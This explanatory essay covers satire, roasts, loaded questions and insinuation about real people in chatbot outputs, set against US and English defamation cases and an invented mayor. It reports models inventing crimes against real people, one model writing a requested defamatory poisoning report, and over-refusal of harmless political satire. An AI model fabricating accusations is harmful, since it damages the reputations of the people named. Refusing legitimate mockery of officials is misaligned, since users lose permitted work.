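# Satire, jokes and insinuation about real people in language model outputs

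## Jokes, hypotheticals and accusations about named people

People ask language models to make fun of other people through roasts, satire and, often, parody. A roast is a series of comic insults about one person. Satire is humour that criticises a person or institution through exaggeration, irony or invention, and parody is satire that imitates the form or voice of its target or of a genre such as the news report. Many of the results are ordinary comedy, but some contain a factual charge, which is an open or implied claim, one that evidence could prove true or false, that a named person did something wrong. A false charge in a joke may do no damage if every reader knows it is a joke, but it can do the same harm as any other false accusation when it reaches readers who don't.

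Computer-written satire is older than today's chatbots. *Who's Laughing Now?*, a survey of computational humour by Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), describes how Horvitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write satirical headlines in 2020, using examples from The Onion and background facts from Wikipedia and CNN. Chatbot users can now ask for similar headlines about any person.

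### How a language model comes to write about a person

A language model is a program that produces text by computing which words are likely to follow the user's words and its own output so far. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, say that such a model does not generally copy passages from its training texts. It can therefore write a new story about a mayor whom nobody has ever satirised, but it can also report a criminal conviction that appears in no source.

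Developers steer this process mainly through system prompts and post-training. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company running a chatbot places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. A comedy website might use one to tell the model that every request is for a sketch. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as refinement for specific tasks after the main training on datasets. Developers use it, among other things, to teach a model when to refuse a request.

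Post-training can greatly change how often a model refuses, but the effect is hard to predict. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text on questions that the image didn't contain enough evidence to answer. After the same kind of post-training, one model refused 31.1% of the time and another 88.7%. A developer who has taught one model to decline the right things therefore can't assume that the same method will work on another.

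### The elements of defamation

Defamation is a false factual statement about an identifiable person, passed to someone else, that damages the person's reputation. Lawyers call it libel in writing and slander in speech. In the United States the person who sues, the plaintiff, generally has to prove five things, which Legal Momentum's *A Guide to Defamation for Survivors of Sexual Assault or Harassment* lists:

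1. Publication, which means only that the statement reached at least one person other than its subject. A private letter to one employer is enough.
2. A false statement of fact.
3. Identification: the statement is about the plaintiff, and readers can tell.
4. Harm to the plaintiff's reputation.
5. Fault, meaning that the speaker was at least careless about the truth, and in some cases a good deal worse than careless.

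The details of defamation law vary from state to state, as Digital Media Law Project's *Defamation* notes, but every state requires a false statement. A true statement isn't defamation, however much it hurts, and neither is a plain insult. Justia's *Defamation Law* contrasts calling someone a "cheapskate" with falsely claiming that their business is unsanitary. Only the claim about the business can be checked. Opinions aren't defamation either, as long as they imply no facts, according to CALI's *Introduction to Defamation's Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)*, an open textbook. That condition matters a lot for comedy because jokes rely heavily on implication, and courts have had to develop tests for when a joke amounts to a statement of fact.

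A statement can identify someone without naming them. L. B. Sullivan, the elected commissioner who supervised the police in Montgomery, Alabama, sued over a newspaper advertisement that described, with several errors, how the police had treated civil rights protesters. The advertisement did not name him, but he argued that "police" meant him, and an Alabama jury awarded him the full $500,000 he had asked for. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the award in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), in part because the evidence did not show that the statements were about him.

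The case is best known for its other holding, that a public official who sues over statements about official conduct must prove actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to spite, so a critic who loathes the mayor but gets a fact wrong in good faith has not acted with actual malice.

The same burden falls on public figures, here meaning people whose office or prominence gives the public a recognised interest in criticising them. Some are so famous that they count as public figures in every context. More often, a person steps into one controversy and becomes a public figure for that controversy only. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.*, decided ten years after Sullivan's case, the U.S. Supreme Court gave two reasons for treating public figures differently from private individuals. They usually have better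 access to the media, so they have a better chance of answering false claims. More important, in the Court's view, people who seek office or prominence accept closer scrutiny. Private plaintiffs need to prove less, and each state may set its own standard of fault for their cases as long as it requires some fault. The plaintiff in *Gertz*, a lawyer, had published books and served in civic organisations, but he still counted as a private individual, and none of the prospective jurors had heard of him.

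Both rules remain in force. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case that would have let it revisit the actual malice standard, with Justices Thomas and Gorsuch dissenting, as Quinn reported in *Supreme Court turns away Alan Dershowitz's defamation case against CNN*. The standard does not protect the press from every defamation claim. In August an Alabama jury awarded $9.25 million to a former college basketball player whom The New York Times had wrongly placed at the scene of a fatal shooting, according to CBS News' *New York Times defamed ex-college basketball player Kai Spears* (2026). The paper had corrected the story within days. Kennedy (2026), in *Public figures, private figures and why the difference matters*, counts it as the first libel case the paper has lost in more than sixty years.

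### Six requests about Mayor Orbach

Lena Orbach is the invented mayor of an invented town. In this example, she has never taken a bribe, and nobody has accused her of taking one. Users send a chatbot six requests about her.

| Request | What a compliant answer asserts | What it implies | Who supplied the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) "Roast Mayor Orbach" | Insults and exaggerations: she is vain, her speeches cure insomnia | Nothing that evidence could settle, unless a gag slips in a charge | Nobody. Any charge in the answer comes from the model |
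| (2) A mock news story in which she sells the town bridge to a troll | An impossible event | At most, that she is careless with public property | The user, but nobody could believe it |
| (3) A mock news story in which prosecutors charge her with taking 40,000 euros from a builder | A specific crime and a specific prosecution | That she is corrupt | The user |
| (4) "Why did Mayor Orbach take the builder's money?" | A motive | That she took the money | The user, inside the question |
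| (5) "Suppose she were a thief. How would she hide it?" | Nothing about what she has actually done | Perhaps that the description fits her, depending on the details | The user supplies the crime, the model the method |
| (6) A joke hinting at where the road budget goes | Nothing improper | That she pockets it | The user supplies the hint, the model sharpens it |

The bridge story and the builder story belong to the same genre, and a user might ask for both in the same tone. The frame of a text is the set of signals that tell a reader it is a joke or fiction, such as the request, the outlet, a label or the style. The troll in the bridge story is a signal within the text itself, while the builder story's only signal may be the request. Loakman and colleagues list, among the main theories of humour, the idea that something is funny when it breaks a norm but is harmless. Selling a bridge to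 a troll easily meets both conditions. Taking 40,000 euros from a builder also breaks a norm, but it is harmless only to readers who already know it didn't happen.

For the user who asked for it, the builder story is a performative assertion, a statement that both sides know is not the speaker's own claim, as in fiction or role-play. It is hard to tell apart from its opposite, a sincere assertion, mainly because the two can use identical words.

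"Why did Mayor Orbach take the builder's money?" is a loaded question because it assumes an unproved charge, even though grammatically the user has claimed nothing. An answer that explains she had campaign debts treats the bribe as fact and adds a motive. The model can avoid both by first noting that there is no record of any such payment. A hypothetical in which she is a thief is safer on its face, since "suppose" shows that what follows isn't a report. False invoices and shell companies could fit any thief, but an answer that includes her actual brother-in-law and last spring's actual paving contract reads much more like a tip-off.

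Insinuation conveys an accusation without stating it, so the speaker can deny having made it. An example is the joke that the road budget does reach one street every year, and the mayor lives on it. Both claims could be true, but the reader infers that the mayor is steering the money to that street.

Test designers treat requests like these as hard cases. *SafePyramid* (2026) is a benchmark for systems that check conversations against a written policy. Its defamation scenarios include a "fictional but realistic-sounding press release" about a politician's scandalous behaviour, written for comedy, and a roast monologue that "blurs humor and factual claims".

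### Charges that users request and charges that models invent

In all of these cases except the roast, the user supplied the accusation or at least hinted at it. Models also produce accusations that nobody asked for. In an interview, Technology Policy Institute's *Large Libel Models* (2023), the law professor Eugene Volokh distinguished the two situations by what the user knows. If a user tells a chatbot to make up an accusation against a named man and it answers that he stole from petty cash, Volokh doesn't consider that libel, because the user knows the answer is false. But if the user asks whether the man has committed any crimes and the chatbot reports a conviction that never happened, the user has every reason to believe it.

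Language models have invented charges against real people in several known cases. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) lists one in which ChatGPT falsely said a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a case similar to Orbach's, in which ChatGPT falsely said a mayor had committed bribery and been imprisoned, when he had been the whistleblower. A few such cases have led to lawsuits against AI companies. The law firm Haynes Boone discusses one by Mark Walters, a radio host who ChatGPT wrongly said had been accused of embezzlement.

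Henderson and colleagues explain that a model can usually get the facts right about people whose names appear often in its training data, but falls back on statistical association for rarer names. An older version of ChatGPT reported that Lemley, one of the three co-authors, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. He hadn't, but he had written academic articles about trade secrets. The false reports read just like true ones, down to made-up quotations from reputable newspapers. Small-town mayors are presumably vulnerable to such errors, because they are prominent enough for people to ask about them but the model has little information about them.

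The source of a falsehood is clearer when the user requested the accusation. *HarmProfile* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which a user asked Qwen3.6-35B, a current open-weight model, for a "defamatory report" that a famous businessman had deliberately poisoned a water supply, and the model wrote it. The James Madison Institute (2025) has proposed that in some circumstances the law should treat the user as the originating speaker of such a text, though it adds that the model should ideally refuse. Volokh's point about petty cash covers the user who asked, but it helps little once that user sends the text to someone else.

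A loaded question supplies a premise, and a model that accepts it will invent the details. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a test for something similar, which gave the Apertus models a two-stage prompt about a nonexistent lawsuit. It reports that the models almost always rejected the premise, except in the one low-resource language tested (a language with little text available for training).

Roasts can also blur the line between jokes and accusations. A user who types "Roast Mayor Orbach" is asking for insults, not accusations, but a model that favours likely text will tend to produce familiar jokes, and the most familiar joke about a mayor is that she takes bribes. If the roast mentions an envelope of cash from a builder, the user may well assume the model picked that up from the news. A requested joke can therefore contain an invented accusation that the user is in no position to recognise.

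### Two errors

A model can mishandle these requests by spreading a believable falsehood about a real person. It risks this if it writes the builder story as a straight-faced news report, ready to post. Refusing legitimate mockery of the powerful is also a mistake, and a model makes it if it won't write the bridge story because the story involves a politician and a corrupt sale. This is a form of over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

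Judges have faced a version of this trade-off for decades. In Gertz's case, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that publishers would censor themselves if they had to guarantee every fact, so the Constitution "requires that we protect some falsehood in order to protect speech that matters". The Court also rejected complete immunity because it would sacrifice people's reputations, observing in a footnote that "the truth rarely catches up with a lie". It declined to weigh each case individually because the results would be unpredictable, and accepted that broad rules would fit some cases badly.

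The comparison with courts is limited. A court rules after the event, with evidence about who read the statement and how it affected them, while a model has to respond immediately without knowing where the text will go. But a refusal punishes nobody, and the user can still write the joke unaided, so a single wrong refusal does less harm than a wrong verdict. That is less reassuring when one model serves millions of people and refuses them all in the same way.

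Making a model stricter or more lenient mostly reduces one error by increasing the other. An instruction never to joke about an official's honesty would stop the builder story but also the bridge story. To reduce both errors, the model must get better at telling the two stories apart, which is harder to achieve by instruction. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which calls the errors harmful compliance and false refusal, reports that system prompts change a model's overall readiness to refuse more than they improve its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

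The right balance also depends on the target. Orbach holds public power and can call a press conference. If the same builder story named her neighbour, a refusal would hardly limit public debate, and the falsehood would be much harder to undo.

### When a machine writes the joke

People wrote unfair jokes about mayors long before chatbots, and most of the questions above would also arise if a human columnist took the requests. Chatbots do change a few things, including volume. In an afternoon, a columnist produces one builder story, while a user with a chatbot can get fifty, each with a different builder and a different sum.

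Generated text has no known author, so readers lack the clue they get from a columnist's name when they know what sort of thing that columnist writes. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that models now produce writing that readers cannot distinguish from human work. The missing author does not by itself rule out a defamation claim. The same article cites Volokh's argument that people have long brought such claims over errors in the operation or design of machines, where no human intended to write the offending statement.

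Copying matters most for the builder story. In the chat window, the request for a mock news story appears directly above the result. If a user copies only the story into a message or post, readers may have no sign that it was a joke, whereas a clipping from a satirical newspaper tends to keep part of the masthead.

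## When a joke counts as a statement of fact

When a satirist is sued for defamation, American judges ask whether a reasonable reader could take the text as stating actual facts about the person suing. The claim fails if no reasonable reader could, however cruel the joke. Otherwise, the usual defense that the text was a joke isn't enough on its own, because the writer's comic intentions do little to change what the text means. The main difficulty is deciding who the reasonable reader is and how much that reader knows.

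### A parody that nobody believed

In November 1983 the sex magazine Hustler printed a parody of an advertisement for the liqueur Campari. In the real advertisements, celebrities talked about their "first times", which turned out to mean their first taste of the drink. Hustler's version was a made-up interview in which Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister and political commentator, recalled drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. In small print at the bottom of the page, Hustler told readers not to take the parody seriously, and it listed the piece as fiction in the table of contents.

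Falwell sued for libel and for intentional infliction of emotional distress, a separate claim that concerns hurt feelings rather than reputation. The jury rejected the libel claim, finding that nobody could reasonably understand the parody as describing actual facts or events, but awarded him $100,000 for his distress, plus punitive damages of $50,000 each from the magazine and its publisher, Larry Flynt. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award without dissent. It held that public figures cannot win damages for distress over a parody like this one unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice.

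Falwell had argued that the parody was too outrageous to deserve the protection that political cartoons enjoy. Chief Justice Rehnquist agreed that it was "at best a distant cousin" of such cartoons. He thought public debate would probably lose little if a principled standard could separate the two, but he doubted that one existed. Jurors judging outrageousness would rely on their own tastes or their dislike of what the speaker was saying. Rehnquist also refused to make the speaker's motive decisive, because cartoonists often set out to wound. His main example was Thomas Nast, whose drawings in Harper's Weekly attacked the corrupt New York politician William "Boss" Tweed after the Civil War.

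The decision strongly defends offensive parody but gives less help with believable parody. The justices accepted the jury's finding that nobody would believe the Campari interview, so they did not have to decide how plausible an invented story may be. Justice White, who agreed with the result, remarked that the actual malice rule had little to do with the case because the parody asserted no fact.

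### Opinion and rhetorical hyperbole

Two years later the Court considered a newspaper column that was meant seriously. In 1974 a high school wrestling match in Maple Heights, Ohio, had ended in a brawl that injured several people. The home team's coach, Michael Milkovich, testified about it before the state's athletic association, which put the team on probation, and then in a lawsuit, where a court overturned the probation. The day after the court ruled, the sports columnist Theodore Diadiun wrote that anyone who had attended the match "knows in his heart" that Milkovich and the school superintendent had lied under oath. Milkovich sued the newspaper, and the litigation lasted nearly fifteen years.

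Ohio's highest court, ruling in the superintendent's parallel lawsuit, decided that the column was protected opinion. The judges reasoned that readers could tell from the caption "TD Says" that they were getting one man's view, and described the sports page as a traditional home for "cajoling, invective, and hyperbole". The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990). Rehnquist, again writing for the Court, said that "In my opinion Jones is a liar" can damage a reputation as much as "Jones is a liar", because both imply that the speaker knows of facts showing that Jones lied. Calling Mayor Jones a liar is therefore a legal risk even with "in my opinion" in front, but a speaker may safely say that the mayor shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin, because no evidence could prove that remark false.

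The Court concluded that a jury could read Diadiun's column as an accusation of perjury. His wording wasn't loose or figurative enough to dispel that impression, and anyone could check the charge by comparing what Milkovich had said at the two hearings. The Court sent the case back to Ohio for further proceedings without finding that the newspaper had defamed Milkovich. But it rejected the defence based on the customs of the sports page, because Diadiun's sentences weren't exaggerated.

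Exaggeration can protect a speaker even when the words name a crime. Lawyers use the term "rhetorical hyperbole" for language so inflated or figurative that readers don't take it literally. Rehnquist's opinion gives two examples. *Greenbelt Cooperative Publishing Association v. Bresler* (1970) involved a Maryland newspaper's report that people at public meetings had called a property developer's bargaining position "blackmail". He wanted a zoning variance from the city while it was trying to buy other land from him. The Court decided that even the most careless reader would understand the word as a complaint about hard bargaining. In *Letter Carriers v. Austin* (1974), it reached the same result for a union publication that described workers who wouldn't join as traitors.

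In both cases readers could tell from the surrounding text what the speaker was really complaining about. Readers of "Mayor Orbach's budget is highway robbery" can likewise see that the complaint is about the budget. "Mayor Orbach robbed the highway fund" uses nearly the same words, but it describes an event that auditors could check for.

An opinion is also safer when the speaker discloses the facts behind it. In *Farah v. Esquire Magazine* (2013), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, gives the example of someone who calls Jones a liar because he cheats on his taxes. If Jones has recently been convicted of tax evasion and the speaker doesn't imply any other facts, Jones can't sue over the word "liar", because listeners can judge from the conviction whether the word is fair.

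If someone says only "I think the mayor is a crook", listeners have no facts to assess and may suppose that the speaker knows something they don't. If the speaker says "She spent the road budget on a fountain, so I think she's a crook", they can judge the conclusion for themselves, provided that she did spend the money that way. Rehnquist warned in *Milkovich* that disclosing facts does not protect a speaker if those facts are wrong or incomplete.

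English judges start similarly, by settling on the single meaning an ordinary reasonable reader would take from the words. They then decide whether that meaning is fact or opinion. Under section 3 of the Defamation Act 2013, the defence of honest opinion requires that the statement was an opinion, that it indicated its basis at least in general terms, and that an honest person could have held the opinion on facts that existed at the time. The defence fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion. The older common-law defence of fair comment had similar conditions. *Milkovich* describes the American version, which under the majority rule did not cover false facts that an opinion implied. An English defendant who relies on truth has to prove it, whereas American plaintiffs have to prove falsity, at least when they sue the media over matters of public concern.

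### The test in steps

For a joke or a mock news story, the American rules come down to a sequence of questions. The D.C. Circuit works through them in *Farah*:

1. What does the whole text say? A judge doesn't pull out one sentence and read it alone.
2. What is its setting? This includes the kind of publication, the genre, the outlet's history of similar pieces and any public controversy that the text comments on.
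3. What would a reasonable reader take the author to be saying, after time for reflection?
4. Does that meaning state or imply a fact about the plaintiff that evidence could prove false?
5. Would that fact damage the plaintiff's reputation?

Judges can answer these questions early in a case, before trial. The D.C. Circuit considers that important because a long lawsuit burdens free speech even if the speaker eventually wins. In Texas, a jury decides what a text means if it is ambiguous.

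The mock story in which Mayor Orbach sells the town bridge to a troll does not count as a statement of fact under the third question, because no reasonable reader would take it as a report. A roast line about her speeches curing insomnia does not count under the fourth, because nobody could disprove that they are dull.

These protections come mainly from rulings on the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, so they are less secure for some speakers. In *Milkovich* the Supreme Court left open whether its rule on proving falsity covers non-media defendants. Erickson and Bunker, in *You Can't Be Serious*, object that a defendant who isn't a media company, or whose words don't concern a public matter, may lose the constitutional protections altogether. They discuss statements that sound literal but that the audience understands differently, and they propose that every plaintiff be required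 to prove that the relevant audience took the words as fact. Their proposal would help the ordinary chatbot user, who is seldom a publisher and may be joking about a neighbour.

### Three invented stories

Three cases about invented stories show how the test works as the inventions become more plausible. In 1979 the sex magazine Penthouse published a story about a baton-twirling Miss Wyoming whose sexual skills made men levitate. Kimerli Pring, the real Miss Wyoming that year, sued and convinced a jury that readers would recognise her. A federal appeals court threw out the verdict in *Pring v. Penthouse International* (1982). As Erickson and Bunker recount, the judges declined to create a special exemption for satire and said that labelling the story "fiction" or "humor" made no difference. They asked only whether readers could reasonably understand the disputed passages as describing actual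 facts about Pring or events in which she took part. They concluded that readers could not, because the events were physically impossible.

One judge dissented. He argued that levitation is fiction, but the sexual act in the story is something people really do, and a writer shouldn't escape responsibility for alleging it by adding a fantasy. The majority read the passages as a whole and found them to be fantasy throughout. The dissent's point matters for mock news because a story with impossible details can still make a central accusation that could be true.

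In 1999 a 13-year-old in Ponder, Texas, was arrested and spent five days in juvenile detention for a Halloween story, written for school, about shooting a teacher and two classmates. Judge Darlene Whitten ordered the detention, and the district attorney, Bruce Isaacks, declined to prosecute. The Dallas Observer, an irreverent weekly, responded with a mock news story, "Stop the madness", without labelling it as satire. In the story, the authorities jail a six-year-old girl for her book report on Maurice Sendak's *Where the Wild Things Are*. It included invented quotations from Whitten and Isaacks, who sued for libel.

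The humour defence failed at first. In 2002 the Texas Court of Appeals refused to end the case because a reasonable person could take the story as fact, which is the third question in the test. *Texas Satire Case Leaves Writers Exposed*, an article from AAN, a trade association of alternative newspapers, explains that the judges saw no obvious clues that the story was not straight news. They also noted that, at a time of violence in schools, it described nothing impossible. Some readers had believed it, and there were calls for the two officials to resign.

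In *New Times, Inc. v. Isaacks* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court reversed a lower court's ruling on a newspaper's satirical story about a six-year-old girl. It thought the lower court had underestimated the reasonable reader, who has ordinary intelligence, takes some care and reads past the first two paragraphs. Such a reader would notice that officers put the girl in ankle shackles partly because she had once sprayed a boy with pineapple juice, that she compares Sendak with Salinger and Twain, that the judge in the story calls for "panic and overreaction", and that a religious group goes by the acronym GOOF. The court considered these clues together with the paper's tone, its earlier satires and the real arrest that the story mocked. It said a disclaimer would have helped readers but would not necessarily have settled the matter.

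Two panels of judges therefore applied much the same test to the same page and reached opposite answers, depending on how alert they assumed the reader to be. At the Texas Supreme Court's oral argument, transcribed under the title *New York Times v. Isaacks* (2004), a judge asked about satire so subtle that perhaps one person in a thousand gets it. The newspaper's lawyer conceded that this could decide the case. So even the winning side didn't claim that a joke only a handful of readers understood would be safe.

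The officials in *Isaacks* also argued that the paper had shown actual malice simply because it knew its invented quotations were false. The Texas Supreme Court rejected this argument because it would make every satirist guilty of actual malice. The court asked instead whether the publisher knew that readers could reasonably take the article as fact, or recklessly disregarded that possibility. The paper had good evidence that it had done neither. Its staff had discussed whether to fool readers or let them in on the joke, and they chose a child too young for detention to signal that the article was satire. The editor had also asked for changes to make the satire more obvious. The staff's wish to ridicule the officials did not count as actual malice.

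*Farah* is the hardest of the three cases to reconcile with the view that the clues to satire must be in the text itself. In May 2011, three weeks after Barack Obama released his full birth certificate, Jerome Corsi published a book arguing that Obama was not eligible to be president. A day later, Esquire's politics blog falsely announced that the book's publisher, Joseph Farah, was recalling and pulping all 200,000 copies, and included a made-up quote in which he admitted factual errors. About ninety minutes later, Esquire added a note saying the post was satire. According to the complaint, customers had already begun asking for refunds and some shops had pulled the book.

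The D.C. Circuit ruled for Esquire anyway. It held that confusion among actual readers doesn't decide a case, since satire always fools someone at first. It looked instead to the blog's intended readers, who, it reasoned, followed politics, knew that Esquire published satire and would have found it inconceivable that Farah had abandoned his cause overnight. The post also contained jokes, including an invented Corsi book on a moon landing cover-up and a foul-mouthed anonymous source. The court acknowledged that, apart from the headline, the article had little of the exaggerated mimicry typical of parody.

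The strongest clue that the story was a joke was its contrast with Farah's well-known views, so readers who didn't know those views would have had much less evidence of that. A court might have treated a similar joke about an obscure publisher as a statement of fact.

### "It was a joke, so nobody was accused"

Someone who asks for the story in which prosecutors charge Orbach with taking 40,000 euros from a builder might argue that nobody has accused the mayor of anything. They would say that they asked for a joke, that reasonable readers recognise jokes, and that people who recognise a joke don't come away believing a factual charge.

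The claim about intention can be true of both the troll and the builder mock news stories, but it proves little about what either text means, since judges look at what a reader would understand. Intention can matter later, when a plaintiff has to prove fault. In *Isaacks*, however, the staff's good intentions helped because they had acted on them by planting clues that readers could find.

The claim that reasonable readers will recognise the joke is true of the bridge story, since a story with a troll in it is obviously invented, but mostly false of the builder story. Officials do take bribes, prosecutors do charge them, and 40,000 euros is an ordinary sum for a bribe. To recognise the joke, a reader would need context, such as a satirical outlet or a public controversy that the story plainly exaggerates. Orbach's story has no such outlet, and in the example nobody has ever suspected her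 of anything. The story also passes the fourth question in the test, since court records would show whether she had been prosecuted.

Adding a few absurd details may not solve the problem. Suppose the builder delivers the money on a donkey and the town clerk records it under "bribes, miscellaneous". A reader would see that the report isn't literal, and under the *Isaacks* approach the story would probably be safe. But the *Pring* dissent has some force here, because a donkey doesn't make bribery impossible. A reader could dismiss the delivery as a joke and still conclude that the mayor takes money from builders.

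That possibility also weakens the claim that people who recognise a joke don't come away believing an accusation. Readers of satire look for the criticism behind the invention. The D.C. Circuit observed in *Farah* that satire works as social comment because it is often grounded in truth. The Dallas Observer's story about a jailed six-year-old was based on the real detention of a 13-year-old, and Esquire's recall notice was based on a real book whose argument had just collapsed. A reader of the bridge story might find the view that Orbach is careless with public property, which is an opinion, but a reader of the builder story will find only the idea that she is corrupt, which no public fact supports.

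The argument therefore works for the troll but not for the builder, at least when the builder story appears without context. A satirist can still joke about bribery. If Orbach had really been charged with taking the money, the satirist could invent a great deal about the trial, because readers would know which part was news.

### When the only reader asked for the joke

All of these cases involved publications with many readers, so judges had to imagine a typical one. A chatbot's answer usually has only one reader at first, the person who typed the request. One reader is enough for a defamation claim, and a court can find out what that reader actually understood.

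Erickson and Bunker describe *Fikes v. Furst*, a 2003 New Mexico Supreme Court case that grew out of a long feud between two anthropologists. Peter Furst had told colleagues that the University of Michigan had disowned Jay Fikes and was sorry it had ever given him a doctorate. Taken literally, that is a damaging statement of fact. But only a few people had heard it, and lawyers could question them under oath. One said the remarks were typical of what he heard among anthropologists, and another called them extreme but within the range of academic talk. The court ruled for Furst because his listeners hadn't taken the words literally.

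The judges reasoned that Furst's listeners thought he was conveying something other than the ordinary meaning of his words, whereas a listener who takes a statement literally and disbelieves it has still heard an accusation. A user who asks a chatbot to invent a bribery charge against Orbach is in much the same position as Furst's listeners.

This reasoning is weaker when the user can't tell which parts are invented. Furst's colleagues knew him and how people in their field talked about each other. Someone who has just moved to Orbach's town and asks for "a satirical article about the mayor's scandals" may assume that the scandals are real and only the jokes are made up. The reasonable reader in that conversation requested satire but lacks the background knowledge that Esquire's readers had.

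The audience changes again if the user sends the story to other people. American judges disagree about whose understanding should then count. In *Knievel v. ESPN* (2005), a federal appeals court considered a caption on an extreme sports website that called the motorcycle stuntman Evel Knievel a "pimp". The majority read the word as the site's young audience would, as slang for someone cool, and ruled against Knievel. Judge Bea dissented, arguing that a court has to consider everyone the publication reached as well as its intended audience.

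Erickson and Bunker side with the majority because speakers can assess their legal risk only if courts judge their words by the audience they were addressing. That rule is reasonable for a website with regular readers, but it offers little protection to a user who posts the builder story in a local residents' group, because the group is then the audience the user chose. Even if its members read to the end, they would not find the kind of clues that the hasty reader in *Isaacks* could have found.

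## Insinuation, loaded questions and hypotheticals

The builder story about Mayor Orbach states its accusation openly, but many accusations are never stated. Readers infer them from what the writer chose to mention, or pick them up from a question that assumes they are true. Philosophers of language have described how both happen, and judges have had to decide when a speaker is responsible for an accusation that was only implied.

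### Implicature and presupposition

The philosopher Paul Grice used the word "implicature" for what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of a remark by relying on listeners to assume the remark is helpful. Suppose a reporter asks the town treasurer whether Mayor Orbach is honest, and he replies, "She has never been convicted of anything." The sentence is true and, taken literally, speaks well of her. But the reporter concludes that the treasurer doesn't think she is honest, because he would have said so if he did. The treasurer could still add "and I'd trust her with my house keys" without contradicting himself. Since speakers can cancel an implicature in this way, they can also deny that they meant it.

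A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, give the example "How old is the king of France?" Anyone who answers "65" has accepted that France has a king. A presupposition usually remains when a sentence is negated or turned into a question, so "Does Orbach regret taking the money?" and "Orbach doesn't regret taking the money" both assume that she took it. Answering the question with yes or no accepts that assumption, so anyone who disputes it has to reject the question itself.

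Listeners often accept what a sentence presupposes and adjust their beliefs to fit, which linguists call accommodation. They do this more readily when the presupposition is plausible. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, point out that a listener will more readily accept "I have to take my dog to the vet" than the same sentence about a penguin. A mayor taking a bribe is also plausible, so listeners may accept it when a question presupposes it. The paper also cites research in which presuppositions often persuaded people better than direct assertions, and in which people processed them faster and less carefully.

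### "Only joking" and "just asking"

Elisabeth Camp, a philosopher of language, published an influential account of insinuation in 2018. On this account, an insinuating speaker gets a message across without publicly committing to it. Both people in the conversation may know exactly what the speaker meant, but if challenged, the speaker can offer another reading of the same words. The treasurer, for example, can say that he was only talking about her criminal record.

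The question of how believable an alternative reading must be to excuse an insinuation came up in the Senate in June 2017. Senator James Risch was questioning former FBI director James Comey about President Trump's remark that he hoped Comey could let the Flynn investigation go, and Risch stressed that a hope isn't an order. APA's *Sounds of Silence* (2017), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, points out that if even the remotest reinterpretation clears the speaker, insinuation works as a "get out of jail free" card.

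In *Just saying, just kidding*, Camp takes a middle position on both insinuation and jokes. Both give speakers considerable protection, but speakers are still answerable for the hidden message if every reasonable interpretation of their words commits them to it.

"Only joking" and "just asking" are the same defence, even though the joker may have made the accusation in full and the questioner hasn't asserted anything. Each speaker admits to the words but denies any commitment to the accusation, which leaves the target to prove what the speaker thought. A target who complains also looks humourless or afraid of questions. Someone who jokes about where Orbach's road budget goes can use both excuses at once.

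In *Insinuations, Indirect Speech Acts, and Deniability*, Monaco questions an assumption he finds in Camp and several others, that people who insinuate something must intend to use its deniability. People also insinuate out of politeness. A clerk who tells a new colleague, "I'd get a second signature on anything the mayor sends down," still seems to be insinuating something even if the clerk only wants to avoid an ugly word and would admit the suspicion if asked. If Monaco is right, a remark can be deniable without the speaker planning to deny it, which makes the idea easier to apply to a language model.

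### Defamation by implication in the United States

American judges call an implied accusation "defamation by implication". These cases are hard when every stated fact is true, because truth normally defeats a defamation claim.

Robert White was a Washington police lieutenant who needed to pass a drug test to become a captain. His first urine sample tested positive for marijuana. The clinic should have sent it to an outside laboratory for confirmation, but called him back for a second sample, and a member of the police department carried both to the laboratory. The laboratory found both samples clean. White got his promotion and later ran the narcotics squad. Two years later the police union, the Fraternal Order of Police, wrote to the U.S. Attorney and the mayor about the irregularities, and The Washington Post and NBC reported the story. White sued the union, the Post and NBC.

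In *White v. Fraternal Order of Police* (1990), Judge Mikva wrote for the D.C. Circuit that reporting true facts isn't defamatory merely because a reader could draw a damaging inference from them. The manner or language of the report must supply further evidence that the speaker "intends or endorses the defamatory inference". The Post and NBC won under this test, but the union didn't. Its letters referred to officials subverting the tests to protect one another, and a footnote listed the bribery statutes that someone might have broken. The court left it to a jury to decide whether the letters accused White of using drugs and bribing his way to a promotion.

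The order of the facts can be enough to insinuate something. Mikva discusses an earlier case about a publication that reported an expert witness's fee of $5,000 a day and then added that the other side usually paid $250 to $500. Both figures could be accurate, but putting them side by side suggested that the witness's testimony was for sale.

Although the test refers to intention or endorsement, the evidence for either has to be in the communication, so nobody has to establish what the speaker was thinking. Mikva says that speakers can't defend themselves by showing they never meant a defamatory meaning if readers could reasonably find it in the words.

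Three years later the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, used the same test in a case much like that of Orbach's road budget. During the build-up to the Gulf War, Roger Chapin's charity sold $15 packs of snacks for American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. The Philadelphia Inquirer estimated that the contents cost about $8 wholesale and asked who would benefit more, the soldiers or Chapin. It added that "it is not clear where the rest of the money goes". Chapin said the article had cost the project $1.6 million and sued for $150 million.

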